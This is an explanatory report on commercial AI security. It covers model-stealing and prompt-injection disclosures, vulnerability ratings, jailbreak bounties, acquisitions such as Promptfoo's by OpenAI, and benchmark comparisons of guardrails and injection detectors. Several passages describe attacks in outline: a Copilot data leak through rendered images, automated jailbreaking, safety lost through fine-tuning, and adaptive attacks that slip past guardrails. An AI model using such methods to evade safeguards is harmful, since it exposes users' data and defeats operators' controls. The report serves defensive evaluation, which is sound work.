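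According to a companion web page, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers showed that the attack worked in November 2023 and notified providers in December. After a standard 90-day wait, Google restricted customers' ability to use the two options in the same query, and OpenAI did the same on March 3, 2024. Anthropic had never let customers adjust the likelihood of tokens, so its models were not vulnerable to the attack.

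The repair made the attack more expensive but still possible. Carlini and colleagues calculated that having both options made the attack ten times cheaper, so without the combination the $2,000 attack might cost $20,000. Customers got this protection automatically, but any whose programs used both options together would have had to rewrite them. Carlini and colleagues considered stronger repairs, such as removing one option or adding noise to the scores, but these would have left customers with less functionality.

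Providers that still reveal some probabilities also reveal something about their models. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues determined which number format a model used for its scores from only 20 probabilities, all obtained in a single request. They found that OpenAI had switched from a 32-bit format in GPT-4 to a 16-bit format in GPT-4o. This is a much smaller secret than a model's last layer, and a provider could reasonably decide that protecting it isn't worth removing a useful feature.

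### A leak in Copilot

Indirect prompt injection is harder to fix at its source because no one has a reliable way to make a language model ignore every hidden instruction. The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an injection could leak a Copilot user's data through the way the application displayed images in its replies. Microsoft blocked this route with a deterministic defence, which prevents the leak even if the model obeys the hidden instruction. It then looked for variants and blocked similar leaks, including some that used untrusted links.

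Rehberger's research led to a repair that protected people who used Microsoft's Copilot, but not necessarily businesses that had built their own chatbots. If the retailer's website displays replies in the same unsafe way, the retailer has to change it. A free probe in garak tests for conversations leaking to outside servers, which could help the retailer find the problem. Derczynski and colleagues credit the probe to work that Rehberger published under a pseudonym.

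### What counts as a vulnerability

Microsoft needs rules for deciding which reports deserve an urgent repair. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote early guidance for the company on sorting security problems in machine learning. In August 2023, it added AI categories to the severity scale it uses for other software, as it announced in Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). The current version bases severity on what an attacker can do or learn, however ingenious or simple the attack. These are some of the ratings that Microsoft gives:

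| What the attacker can do | Severity |
|---|---|
| Use an injection or adversarial example to take another user's data, with no action by that user | Critical |
| Do the same, but only if the user clicks on something | Important |
| Extract a highly confidential model's design or internal numbers through its answers | Critical |
| Reconstruct confidential records from the training data | Important |
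| Find out whether a confidential record was in the training data | Moderate |
| Extract a service's system prompt | Not a vulnerability |

Adversarial examples and prompt injections are rated on the same severity scale. An image that fools a classifier is therefore rated "critical" or "important" only if the error lets the attacker take someone's data or act on their behalf. Many of the attacks in classic image research would probably not meet that standard, although a misread road sign could be more dangerous than a leaked email.

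Providers disagree about whether extracting a system prompt is a security problem. Amazon's filter treats an attempt to extract one as an attack, and IBM sells a metric for the risk, while Microsoft doesn't count a successful extraction as a vulnerability. Microsoft's position makes sense if developers keep passwords and other secrets out of their prompts, as they should, but a company that has spent months refining a prompt may still want to hide it from competitors.

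Microsoft handles reports of harmful content separately. It classifies them as in or out of scope for investigation but doesn't rate their severity, so a jailbreak that produces only dangerous text gets no severity rating. On June 30, 2026, Anthropic proposed a shared severity score for jailbreaks, modelled on the one security staff use for ordinary software flaws. It is drafting the score with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026). A common score would make it easier to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and perhaps how much to pay for reports of them.

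### Paying for reports

A bounty scheme pays outsiders who find flaws. IBM set one up with HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with security researchers, and offered up to $100,000 in total for jailbreaks of its Granite models. HackerOne invited the participants. IBM kept its guardrail, Granite Guardian, switched on because it saw little point in paying for attacks that the guardrail could already stop.

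IBM tests Granite with its own open-source tool, ARES, according to IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security*. The company reported that only 0.03% of jailbreak attempts on HarmBench succeeded when Granite Guardian protected the model. IBM can learn little more from a benchmark on which so few attacks succeed, so it had reason to look for new ones. Researchers who are offered a bounty may think of attacks that aren't in the benchmark. A bounty also costs less when the defence is good, because the company pays only for what researchers find.

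IBM planned to use the successful attacks to generate synthetic training data for Granite. This would make the attacks less likely to work, but it is a less certain repair than Microsoft's block. It also reaches some users more slowly, because anyone can download Granite and IBM can't update downloaded copies. People who use those copies benefit only if they install a newer version.

### Who pays, and who has to act

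Customers bear most of the cost of testing. Even with a free tool, they pay for model calls and for staff who can interpret the results. Providers pay for most repairs, although researchers often find the flaws at their own expense, and a repair may remove a feature that customers find useful. Providers have a clearer reason to repair their own services than to improve their customers' applications. A leak from Copilot damages Microsoft's reputation, but if a retailer's chatbot leaks data, most of the damage falls on the retailer.

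Developers can update tests very quickly. They can turn a newly published attack into a garak probe with a short piece of code, and a customer can run it the same day. Packaging tests as a finished service takes longer. Microsoft's tool was still a preview 14 months after its launch. OpenAI and Google took about three months to repair the flaw that Carlini and colleagues reported, close to the 90 days the researchers allowed before publishing. A deadline probably makes providers act faster, but researchers can't set one for problems that nobody knows how to solve.

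Customers of a hosted service usually receive repairs automatically, but they can't defend themselves during the months when only the researchers and the provider know about the flaw. Carlini and colleagues argue that attackers may find such flaws anyway, and another research group did discover the same one independently. Customers and attackers then learn about the flaw at the same time, when the research is published. By then the provider has usually repaired its own service, but a business with a similar flaw in its own application may be hearing about it for the first time.

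## What role do start-ups and acquisitions play?

Start-ups connect university research groups with large vendors. A group that discovers an attack rarely has a product that could use the finding, and a vendor with thousands of customers may employ nobody who could have discovered it. Some founders are academics, and others are engineers who needed a tool that didn't exist. Larger companies acquire many of these start-ups and add their technology to existing products.

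### Robust Intelligence and Cisco

Yaron Singer, a Harvard computer science professor, co-founded Robust Intelligence in 2019. The company had announced $44 million in funding by 2021, according to Kovacs in *Cisco to Acquire AI Security Firm Robust Intelligence*, and it later listed JPMorgan Chase, Expedia, Deloitte and IBM among its customers. IBM is a surprising customer because it had offered its own Adversarial Robustness Toolbox for free since 2018. Different parts of IBM may have had different needs, but the purchase suggests that free attack code did not meet the need for a finished product.

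When Singer started the company, few businesses had language model applications to protect. Its early product tested classifiers and similar models, such as those that banks use to score loan applications. Software can test a loan model by changing a few values in an application and checking whether the decision flips. A chatbot's reply has no obvious right answer, so a test needs a way to judge the reply as well as an attack. Filters also have to process prose instead of columns of numbers. Most of the old attacks and detectors were probably of little use for chatbots, but the company could still keep its general plan of testing a model before launch and screening its traffic afterwards. By 2024, customers could buy the testing and the protection together or separately.

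The company's research also shifted to language models, the subject of all three pieces that Cisco highlights. One, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, describes an automated method that jailbroke models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 within minutes. The method uses language models to write and select the attack prompts and needs no access to the target's internals, so a vendor can run it against any customer's chatbot. Another piece is about extracting training data from chatbots.

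The third finding is that fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new data, can weaken its resistance to jailbreaks. A company that fine-tunes a safe model on its own documents may end up with a less safe one, and can no longer rely much on the original developer's test results. That gives it a reason to retest the model and add a guardrail, and Robust Intelligence sold both testing and guardrails. A start-up's research can therefore create demand as well as products, although that doesn't make this finding any less true.

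Cisco was already an investor in Robust Intelligence when it announced in August 2024 that it would buy the start-up. It completed the purchase that September, for a price it didn't disclose. Cisco planned to build the start-up's checks into the networking and security products that already carry its customers' traffic (Cisco, 2024).

A check on the network could inspect the whole prompt on its way to the model, including the furniture retailer's product page, even if the retailer's developers forgot to send that page for screening. But it would need to read encrypted traffic and identify, without tags from the developers, which parts of the prompt came from an outside seller.

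Cisco now describes Robust Intelligence as the core of both AI Defense and Foundation AI. AI Defense continues the start-up's business of testing AI applications and protecting them in use. Foundation AI is a Cisco team that builds language models for security work, such as helping staff investigate attacks on ordinary computers. Part of the expertise in attacking models that Cisco bought now goes into building these language models, which is useful but isn't adversarial robustness work.

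### Promptfoo and OpenAI

Promptfoo came out of Ian Webster's engineering work at the chat service Discord, where he led the team that built language model features. He found that existing security tools couldn't test for problems like prompt injection, so he wrote his own at night and at weekends, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. The first version came out in May 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms. In 2024 he founded a company around it with Michael D'Angelo, a former head of engineering at an identity verification firm. They raised about $23.4 million.

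The software tests a whole application through its chat window or programming interface, as an attacker would. It uses language models to play users and attackers, records which attacks succeed, analyses why, and refines the next ones. Besides jailbreaks and injections, it tests for mistakes specific to the business, such as a chatbot promising a refund it isn't authorised to give.

In July 2025 Promptfoo reported more than 125,000 developers, and over 30 Fortune 500 companies that ran its paid platform in production. Eight months later, *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, by Webster and D'Angelo, gave 350,000 developers and more than a quarter of the Fortune 500, or more than 125 companies. The two company counts may not be comparable, because the later one covers companies where teams "rely on" Promptfoo, and many of those teams may use only the free version. The company had 23 employees. Its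 valuation in July 2025 was $86 million, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI Acquires Promptfoo, Gaining 25% Foothold in Fortune 500 Enterprises*.

Robust Intelligence offered its buyer the ability to invent attacks, which its academic background made credible. Promptfoo's main asset was a tool that hundreds of thousands of developers had already chosen, and much of its value came from making known kinds of attack easy to run against a particular application. A widely used tool may matter more for bringing research into practice, because a new attack helps few people until someone adds it to a tool they already use.

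OpenAI (2026) announced on March 9 that it would buy Promptfoo and build its technology into Frontier, a platform for companies that want AI agents to do office work. It had launched Frontier a month earlier. OpenAI planned to give the platform built-in automated red teaming and reports that would help customers document their tests for regulators and auditors. OpenAI didn't disclose the price. Promptfoo had joined OpenAI by March 16, according to a note Promptfoo added to its code repository.

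Futurum Group argues that OpenAI bought Promptfoo more to sell Frontier than to sell security. It says large companies try out agents but hesitate to deploy them because they can't show that the agents are safe, and that testing tools remove this obstacle. This seems plausible, because Frontier's agents are meant to use customer records and internal systems, and its early customers include State Farm, an insurer, and Intuit, which makes accounting software. If one extra agent contract is worth more than a year of Promptfoo's subscriptions, OpenAI can afford to give the tests away.

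### What happened to the open-source project

OpenAI promised to keep building the open-source project. Webster and D'Angelo added that it would keep supporting many model providers and serving existing customers. The public evidence so far is consistent with this. In April 2026, Promptfoo still used the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the code, and advertised side-by-side comparisons of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Ecosyste.ms lists a new release on May 28. According to AppSec Santa, a directory of security tools, an earlier release in the same series added support for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

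On June 3, OpenAI (2026) also said it was winding down Evals, its own service that let customers write tests and run them from its dashboard, and recommended Promptfoo instead. Evals was to become read-only on October 31 and shut down on November 30. Customers who switch have to recreate their tests, and should check that any language model acting as a judge still grades sensibly. Their tests are then stored in an ordinary file next to their own code. In this respect, the acquisition has made testing less dependent on OpenAI's platform.

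OpenAI now has a separate product for large companies, OpenAI Red Teaming, and OpenAI's *Red teaming* presents Promptfoo as the open-source option. It isn't clear how much of Promptfoo's technology has gone into that product or into Frontier. Open-source businesses often keep the free version but put the best new features in the paid one. If OpenAI did this, it would break neither promise, and outsiders would find it hard to notice at first.

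### Testing models for a company that sells them

A bank could use Promptfoo to compare how well a chatbot built on an OpenAI model and one built on an Anthropic model resist attacks, but OpenAI now owns Promptfoo and has an interest in the result. Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* argues that this is more a problem of trust than of compatibility. Promptfoo still works with other companies' models, but a customer that uses models from several companies has a reason to prefer a testing company that doesn't sell its own.

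TinyFish, a software vendor, makes the complaint more sharply in its newsletter. It points out that Promptfoo's default judge for red teaming runs on GPT-5, that the open-source project and OpenAI's enterprise platform share a team, and that OpenAI has announced no formal separation between them. Anyone can copy the code and start a rival version, but persuading the project's 248 contributors and its corporate users to switch would be much harder.

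Ownership can matter even if nobody rigs a test. Promptfoo's staff choose which attacks to add next and which to run by default. If OpenAI's developers train their models against Promptfoo's attacks before anyone else does, those models will score better on Promptfoo, perhaps by more than they improve against other attacks. A judge built on one company's model might also grade replies more leniently when they resemble that model's own. There is no public evidence that any of these effects has occurred.

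Data sharing is a more immediate concern. Ordinary evaluations run on the customer's computer and send prompts directly to the chosen model provider, according to Promptfoo's *Frequently asked questions*. But a customer who uses the hosted grading for red teaming sends Promptfoo the attack prompt, the chatbot's reply and the grading criteria. The bank would then be giving an OpenAI company a list of attacks that worked on a competitor's model. It can avoid Promptfoo's servers by supplying an OpenAI key, but OpenAI's models would still process the same material, so it has to configure a different provider to keep OpenAI out of the grading.

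The open licence makes these problems easier to manage, because the bank can read the code, add its own attacks and replace the judge. If it suspects bias, it can have models from two companies grade the same replies, then read the replies on which the models disagree. A closed testing product would allow much less of this. Microsoft's and IBM's agent tests raise a similar conflict of interest, but those tests never served as a neutral way to compare rivals.

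### Other deals in 2026

Acquisitions have continued. Palmer (2026), in *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*, describes the main trend of the first half of 2026 as established security companies acquiring expertise in AI agents. SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026) reported the purchase of Enkrypt AI by Anaconda, which distributes software for data scientists. In an interview for Zorz's *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (2026), the analyst Jonathan Care mentioned three more acquisitions.

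| Date | Buyer | Start-up | What the buyer wanted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 (announced) | Akamai | LayerX | Control over how employees use AI in their browsers | Palmer |
| August 2026 (reported) | Anaconda | Enkrypt AI | Security, governance and compliance for AI development | SecurityInfoWatch |
| 2026 | Cisco | Astrix | Identity security for agents and machines | Zorz |
| 2026 | 1Password | Apono | Identity security for agents and machines | Zorz |
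| 2026 | Check Point | Cyata | Identity security for agents and machines | Zorz |

Akamai agreed to pay about $205 million for LayerX. None of these deals grew out of adversarial robustness research as clearly as Cisco's purchase of Robust Intelligence did. Three of them involve identity security products, which control what an agent may log in to and on whose behalf. These products can limit the damage from a prompt injection even if they don't detect it.

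The deals are also weaker evidence of the health of AI security than they might seem, because security companies buy each other all the time. Kovacs cites a count of 178 mergers and acquisitions in the industry in the first half of 2024, or about 30 a month. *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (Kovacs, 2026) lists 37 in October 2026. The companies taking part have changed, however, and those with significant deals that month included the language model developers Anthropic and Cohere. *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business*, published by The Information, reported that OpenAI was in early talks to buy Trail of Bits, a firm that finds and fixes flaws in open-source software.

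### Will AI security remain a separate market?

Care, who works at the analyst firm KuppingerCole, told Zorz that standalone prompt-injection detection is "on borrowed time". He expects it to become part of model providers' own guardrails and of gateways, the checkpoints that a company's AI traffic passes through. He expects the same for tools that scan models for tampering, tools that list the components of an AI system, and most tools that check whether such systems are configured safely.

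Care reasons from the market for fraud detection, which he helped define in an earlier job at Gartner. Vendors there first sold separate pieces, such as a way to recognise a customer's device or a set of rules for suspicious payments. It became a real market when buyers wanted a product that combined all these signals and decided whether to allow each payment as it was being made. Care expects the surviving AI security product to do the same for agents, deciding what an agent may do, and for whom, while it is working.

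At the furniture retailer, such a product would detect the chatbot trying to send a buyer's address to an outside website. It could block the request because the chatbot was handling that buyer's refund, and refunds don't require sending addresses to outside websites. It wouldn't need to find the hidden instruction. If Care is right, the most durable product in AI security may be among those that least need adversarial robustness research.

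The deals he cites don't quite prove his point about injection detection, since all three were for identity security. Prices are better evidence for it. Suppose the retailer's chatbot has 100,000 conversations a month, each with 10,000 characters to check. Checking all billion characters for prompt attacks would cost about $80 with Amazon and $380 with Microsoft, at their prices for long texts. A standalone vendor could hardly fund a research team at these prices, so it needs enormous volume or customers who will pay many times more for better detection.

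One argument for independent vendors is that many companies use several models and don't want a different security product for each. This argument has become weaker for guardrails, because Google and Amazon both let customers apply theirs to models hosted elsewhere. It is stronger for testing, because Microsoft's and IBM's tests for agents work only on their own platforms, and OpenAI has owned the best-known open-source alternative since March.

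Investors still fund independent AI security companies. On September 2, 2026, HiddenLayer, a company founded in Texas in 2022, announced that it had raised $100 million. It scans models for tampering before customers use them, attacks them to find weaknesses, and monitors running systems for prompt injection and attempts to copy a model. HiddenLayer (2026) reported more than 50 new platform customers in a year and said its researchers hold 39 patents. Mark Hatfield, one of its investors, took its growth as evidence that security teams want a separate category of protection for AI, though he has a financial interest in that conclusion. Another company, Alice, raised $140 million for model defences and guardrails, according to a headline alongside SecurityWeek's *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*.

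HiddenLayer's customers include an unnamed developer of frontier models with more than 700 million weekly users. At least one model provider apparently wants outside help, which is evidence against the idea that providers' own guardrails will make such vendors unnecessary. Microsoft's venture fund, M12, has invested in HiddenLayer, so Microsoft profits if HiddenLayer does well, even though Microsoft sells its own Prompt Shields. Lakera, the company behind the password game Gandalf, also had corporate investors. Citi and Dropbox, both customers, took part through their venture arms when it raised $20 million in 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported. Such an investment lets a large company follow a technology before deciding whether to build it, license it or, as Cisco did, buy the start-up.

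HiddenLayer's funding is still weaker evidence against Care's view than it appears. The company plans to spend much of the new money on products that watch what agents do and stop unauthorised actions, which is close to the category he expects to survive. HiddenLayer could therefore prosper even if Care is right about injection detectors. Investors are also funding fewer companies. Funding for security start-ups rose by about 50% in the third quarter of 2026, while the number of deals fell at every stage. The 62 early rounds that quarter raised $1.16 billion, or about $19 million each, so a $100 million round is little guide to the prospects of an ordinary university spin-off.

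HiddenLayer's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions, grew more than tenfold in a year to tens of millions of dollars, according to SiliconANGLE's *As AI security concerns rise, HiddenLayer raises $100M and Huskeys bags $27M* (2026). Gartner expects companies to spend $2.83 billion on AI security tools in 2026 and about $4.78 billion in 2027, according to a Chinese news report, CFi.CN's *AI安全市场爆发式增长 HiddenLayer获1亿美元融资* (2026). Even $50 million in revenue would be less than 2% of the 2026 total. According to the same report, over nine-tenths of HiddenLayer's growth came from customers who joined within the past year. If they signed annual contracts, most will make their first renewal decision in 2027, when their cloud providers will probably offer more of the same functions for a few dollars a month.

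## How well do commercial guardrails work?

Buyers of Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's guardrails mostly have to rely on tests by outsiders. The results depend on which attacks, harmless prompts and settings the testers choose, so a product that catches most attacks in one test can miss most in another.

### IBM's comparison of 15 defences

Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, compared 15 defences on collections of attacks and harmless prompts, nearly all of them public. The researchers worked at IBM, which sells one of the defences, Granite Guardian, and Ambrish Rawat, one of the researchers, had helped build it. They trained four simple classifiers themselves and held back some of the collections, containing 376 attacks and 10,327 harmless prompts, to test the classifiers on unfamiliar prompts. Other developers may have trained their guardrails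 on some of these held-back prompts.

The table shows some of the results on that set. The false positive rates are calculated from the recall, precision and accuracy that Zizzo and colleagues report.

| Defence | Recall | False positive rate | Memory | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | 58.5% | 0.3% | hosted | – |
| OpenAI Moderation | 7.4% | 0.1% | hosted | – |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 94.4% | 5.2% | 16.3 GB | 0.95 s |
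| Llama Guard 2 | 49.7% | 2.2% | 16.1 GB | 0.14 s |
| DeBERTa, a small classifier trained by IBM | 91.0% | 2.9% | 0.4 GB | 0.02 s |
| SmoothLLM | 55.9% | 19% | 13.5 GB | 18 s |
| Check modelled on NeMo Guardrails | 51.9% | over 60% | 26.0 GB | 0.49 s |

SmoothLLM resembles randomised smoothing, but it uses altered copies of the prompt instead of noisy images, and it can take ten extra model calls. The check modelled on NVIDIA's toolkit takes one. That check ran on Vicuna, an old open model, with instructions that IBM had changed, so its very high false positive rate is weak evidence of the rate NVIDIA's customers get.

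DeBERTa caught nearly as many attacks as Granite Guardian, with fewer false alarms and about a fortieth of the memory. Zizzo and colleagues suggest that either public collections of attacks represent real ones well, and a small classifier is enough, or the collections are too narrow to reveal a larger model's advantages. The test results don't distinguish between these explanations, which matters to a buyer deciding whether to pay for the larger model.

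Azure had the highest accuracy of the 15, at 98.3%, but a guardrail that let everything through would have scored 96.5%, because so few of the prompts were attacks.

The paper prints the same Azure figures for IBM's other test set, which had 1,844 attacks and 9,543 harmless prompts. This is apparently a mistake, since a guardrail that missed over 40% of those attacks couldn't be 98.3% accurate. Azure's recall on both sets combined was 26.4%, which implies that it caught about 20% of the attacks in the other set. Much of that set consists of plainly worded harmful requests. Zizzo and colleagues counted these as attacks but tested only Azure's jailbreak detector, not Microsoft's separate filter for harmful content.

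The Azure result is also old. IBM used a preview version from October 2023, the predecessor of Prompt Shields.

### When attacks are rare

In IBM's test, 88% of Azure's alarms were real attacks. A customer would see a much lower share, because attacks made up 3.5% of the test prompts and are probably far rarer in most companies' traffic. Suppose that a million requests include 1,000 attacks. With a recall of 58.5% and a false positive rate of 0.29%, the share of alarms that are real is

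$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 0.585}{1{,}000 \times 0.585 + 999{,}000 \times 0.0029} \approx \frac{585}{585 + 2{,}900} \approx 17\%$$

The guardrail catches 585 attacks, misses 415 and wrongly flags about 2,900 harmless requests. Only about one in six alarms is a real attack, even though the guardrail works exactly as well as it did in the test. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall below 0.06%.

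Granite Guardian would catch 944 of the 1,000 attacks, but it would also flag about 52,000 harmless requests, so one alarm in 56 would be an actual attack. If an employee spent two minutes on each alarm, reviewing Azure's alarms would take about 116 hours and reviewing Granite Guardian's would take about 1,760, roughly a year of full-time work.

How much false alarms matter depends on how flagged messages are handled. If the furniture retailer's chatbot refuses them, Azure's errors would cause it to refuse fewer than three harmless messages in 1,000, which the retailer might accept. The same error rate would be a serious problem for a security team that has to investigate every alarm.

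### Tests of the three big cloud providers

In *Inside AI Guardrails*, Sendín (2026) tested Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's guardrails and Cisco AI Defense on about 80,000 Dutch prompts, 37% of them harmful. All four ran on default or nearly default settings. Cisco's product ranked first. Sendín works for ML6, a company that builds AI systems for clients, and his biography lists collaborations with Cisco.

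| Product | Recall | False positive rate | F1 score | Time for all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco AI Defense | 84.3% | 8.9% | 0.845 | 10 minutes |
| Google Model Armor | 84.6% | 15.5% | 0.802 | 1 hour |
| Azure Content Safety with Prompt Shields | 63.8% | 10.9% | 0.700 | 30 minutes |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 32.7% | 6.9% | 0.453 | 2 hours |

The times partly reflect each provider's limits on how fast customers may send requests. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number:

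$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The F1 score is a poor guide for buyers. A guardrail that blocked every prompt in this test would have a precision of 37% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 score of 0.54. It would be unusable, yet it would score higher than Amazon's guardrail, which lets most customers' prompts through but scores 0.453.

If one request in 1,000 were an attack, these error rates would produce between 105 (Cisco) and 211 (Amazon) false alarms for every real one. Ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer, because ML6 deliberately included ambiguous prompts. Azure's false positive rate was nearly forty times as high in ML6's test as in IBM's. The two tests used different versions of the product, and ML6 also switched on Azure's filter for harmful content.

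Language may have contributed too. Sendín points out that the Dutch word for "how", *hoe*, is spelled like an English insult, so it could trigger a filter built for English. Filters can also miss local forms of abuse. The Singapore government uses its own guardrail, and *LionGuard 2* (2025) gives an example of that guardrail flagging harmful text in local slang that OpenAI's moderation service had missed.

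The consultancy Wavestone got much more favourable results in its undated *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*. All three cloud providers' guardrails had F1 scores above 80% on a public collection of prompts, about a third of them malicious. Amazon's guardrail caught the most malicious prompts, though it caught by far the fewest in the Dutch test. Azure's never flagged a harmless prompt. Wavestone then attacked the three guardrails with Promptfoo, and each blocked between 95% and 97% of the attacks.

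Wavestone advises companies on security, so it has less reason than a vendor to favour one product. But a public collection is a fairly easy test if the providers have trained on it, and Wavestone doesn't report the recall and false positive rates behind its scores. Raising the sensitivity of Google's and Amazon's guardrails caught more attacks but also blocked more harmless prompts, so a ranking at default settings partly reflects the sensitivity each provider chose. The two tests show that a retailer with Dutch customers shouldn't rely on results in English, but they don't show which cloud has the best guardrail for a particular retailer.

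### Harmful content is a different problem

Some benchmarks mainly test whether a guardrail recognises content that breaks a rule, however openly the user asks for it. To build *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents from governments, companies and professional bodies. They had language models write examples that broke each rule, then rewrite them into similar examples that didn't. The benchmark has over 100,000 examples in eight fields, such as finance and education. Most of the researchers were at universities, but two were affiliated with Virtue AI, which sells AI security products.

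Their main table of results gives F1 scores and recall, both multiplied by 100, and readers could easily mistake the first number for accuracy. These are some of the recall figures:

| Guardrail | Finance | Cybersecurity | Messaging on social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 0.0% | 1.8% | 12.7% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 53.0% | 79.7% | 27.9% |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 86.0% | 90.0% | 81.6% |

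The table leaves out the false positive rate, but a reader can estimate it. Rearranging the F1 formula gives the precision. For Granite Guardian on messaging, where the F1 score was 0.711, it is

$$P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1} = \frac{0.711 \times 0.816}{2 \times 0.816 - 0.711} \approx 63\%$$

If half the examples were harmless, as the paired design suggests, Granite Guardian wrongly flagged about 48% of the harmless ones. These were close copies of harmful examples, so they were much harder to judge than ordinary messages. Even so, this error rate makes the high recall look less impressive.

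Azure's zero for finance doesn't mean that the filter is broken. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, tested Azure's text filter on 100 harmful requests in each of 11 categories. It caught 93% of the sexual requests and 90% of those involving hate speech or self-harm, but only 13% of those that threatened someone's privacy and 7% of those about hacking. The filter seems to cover a few traditional kinds of harmful content well and little else. A bank that bought it to stop fraud would be badly disappointed. (Waibl and colleagues tested Azure only once and call the result indicative.)

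*BELLS-O* covers 33 systems from 17 developers, though not Amazon's or Google's cloud guardrails. None of its authors sells guardrails, and the UK AI Security Institute helped fund the work. This independence is fairly unusual. Waibl and colleagues note that the company Guardrails AI publishes an index in which its own products lead most categories. Lakera also runs a benchmark, with 3,007 English inputs, and promises never to train its guardrail directly on them. But some of the inputs come from its private collection of attacks, so Lakera chooses both the test inputs and the training data.

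A guardrail's false positive rate can depend heavily on which requests testers count as harmless. In *BELLS-O*, Lakera's guardrail caught 95.3% of jailbreaks, the highest share of any system, but also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. Waibl and colleagues count those as false positives because the underlying request is innocent. Lakera could reasonably reply that a customer who phrases a request for a recipe as a jailbreak is behaving suspiciously. The guardrail also flagged 20.3% of ordinary harmless requests, which would be harder to defend.

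General-purpose language models were better at distinguishing jailbreaks from harmless imitations. When asked only whether a prompt was harmful, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of jailbreaks and flagged 15.9% of the imitations. It took 1.25 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.21 for Lakera's guardrail, and cost about $1.05 per 1,000 prompts. Openly harmful requests gave little reason to pay this much, because the best small guard models did as well on them as the best general-purpose models. Granite Guardian 3.3 caught 93.1% of those requests with a false positive rate of 0.3%.

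### Training on the test

A guardrail can also score well on a test because its developers trained it on that test or on very similar data. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026), an academic researcher, compared 15 openly available prompt injection detectors on three benchmarks. Liu set each detector to flag 1% of harmless inputs, then measured how many injections it caught.

| Detector | BIPIA (emails, tables and code) | AgentDojo (office and banking agents) | τ-bench (shop agents) |
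|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

PIGuard was the best of the 15 on BIPIA and almost useless on AgentDojo. Its public training data includes 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA. Its recall on BIPIA barely fell when Liu removed the attacks that were in the training data, because the remaining attacks appeared in the same kinds of email and table. The training data also includes most of the attack sentences that Liu used on τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside the data that an agent's tools return. Including them didn't help, as PIGuard caught 52.1% of those attacks and 55.8% of the others.

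Detectors therefore seem to learn the typical appearance of inputs that contain attacks more than how to recognise the attacks themselves. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks without training on either, but it had trained on similar-looking agent data. Waibl and colleagues measured a recall of 92.1% for PIGuard on two other public collections of injections. A buyer could not have predicted the 2.1% from that result alone.

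The model that writes the test prompts can distort the scores. In an early version of *BELLS-O*, a small Mistral model did suspiciously well, catching about 97% of harmful requests, some of which another Mistral model had written. After Waibl and colleagues had a different model paraphrase those requests, its score dropped to 94%, while the other systems' scores hardly changed.

False positives are especially costly for agents, which may need several checks to finish one task. ProtectAI's detector, at its normal setting, flagged 30.1% of the harmless results that tools returned in AgentDojo. A task involved about 3.5 results on average, so if errors were independent, the share of tasks with at least one false alarm would be

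$$1 - (1 - 0.301)^{3.5} \approx 71\%$$

Liu measured 69.1%. PIGuard flagged even the password tool's confirmation that it had updated a password. Liu also found that detectors that raised many false alarms on one agent benchmark tended to do so on the other. A company can measure false alarms before launch by running its own agent on harmless tasks, without collecting any attacks.

### Attackers who adapt

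Most of these tests use a fixed set of attacks, and a high score can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a test contains ten kinds of attack in equal numbers, and a guardrail catches all attacks of nine kinds but none of the tenth. Its recall is 90%, but an attacker who discovers the tenth kind succeeds every time. Real guardrails have gaps like this. For one technique in *BELLS-O*, 17 of 19 systems caught fewer than half the attacks, and the median system caught under 12%.

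An adaptive attacker looks for such gaps, whereas a fixed test finds only those its designers thought of. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported that defences which had done well against fixed attacks failed against adaptive ones. Liu therefore treats the detection rates in the table above as upper bounds. Kang and colleagues also found that most of the 19 guardrails in their study remained vulnerable to attacks optimised to get past them. IBM's robustness score and Microsoft's published results for Spotlighting have the same limitation.

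The usual reply is that a guardrail is only one layer of defence. How much that layer adds depends on whether the guardrail and the model fail on the same injections. Suppose the retailer's guardrail misses 40% of injections, and its model would follow 10% of them without a guardrail. If the two fail independently, only 4% of injections succeed. If the guardrail misses every injection that the model would follow, 10% still succeed and the guardrail makes no difference. The real figure is probably between these two, since an injection that looks like ordinary text can get past both. Limiting the chatbot's tools avoids this problem, and Liu likewise recommends combining detectors with defences built into the surrounding system.

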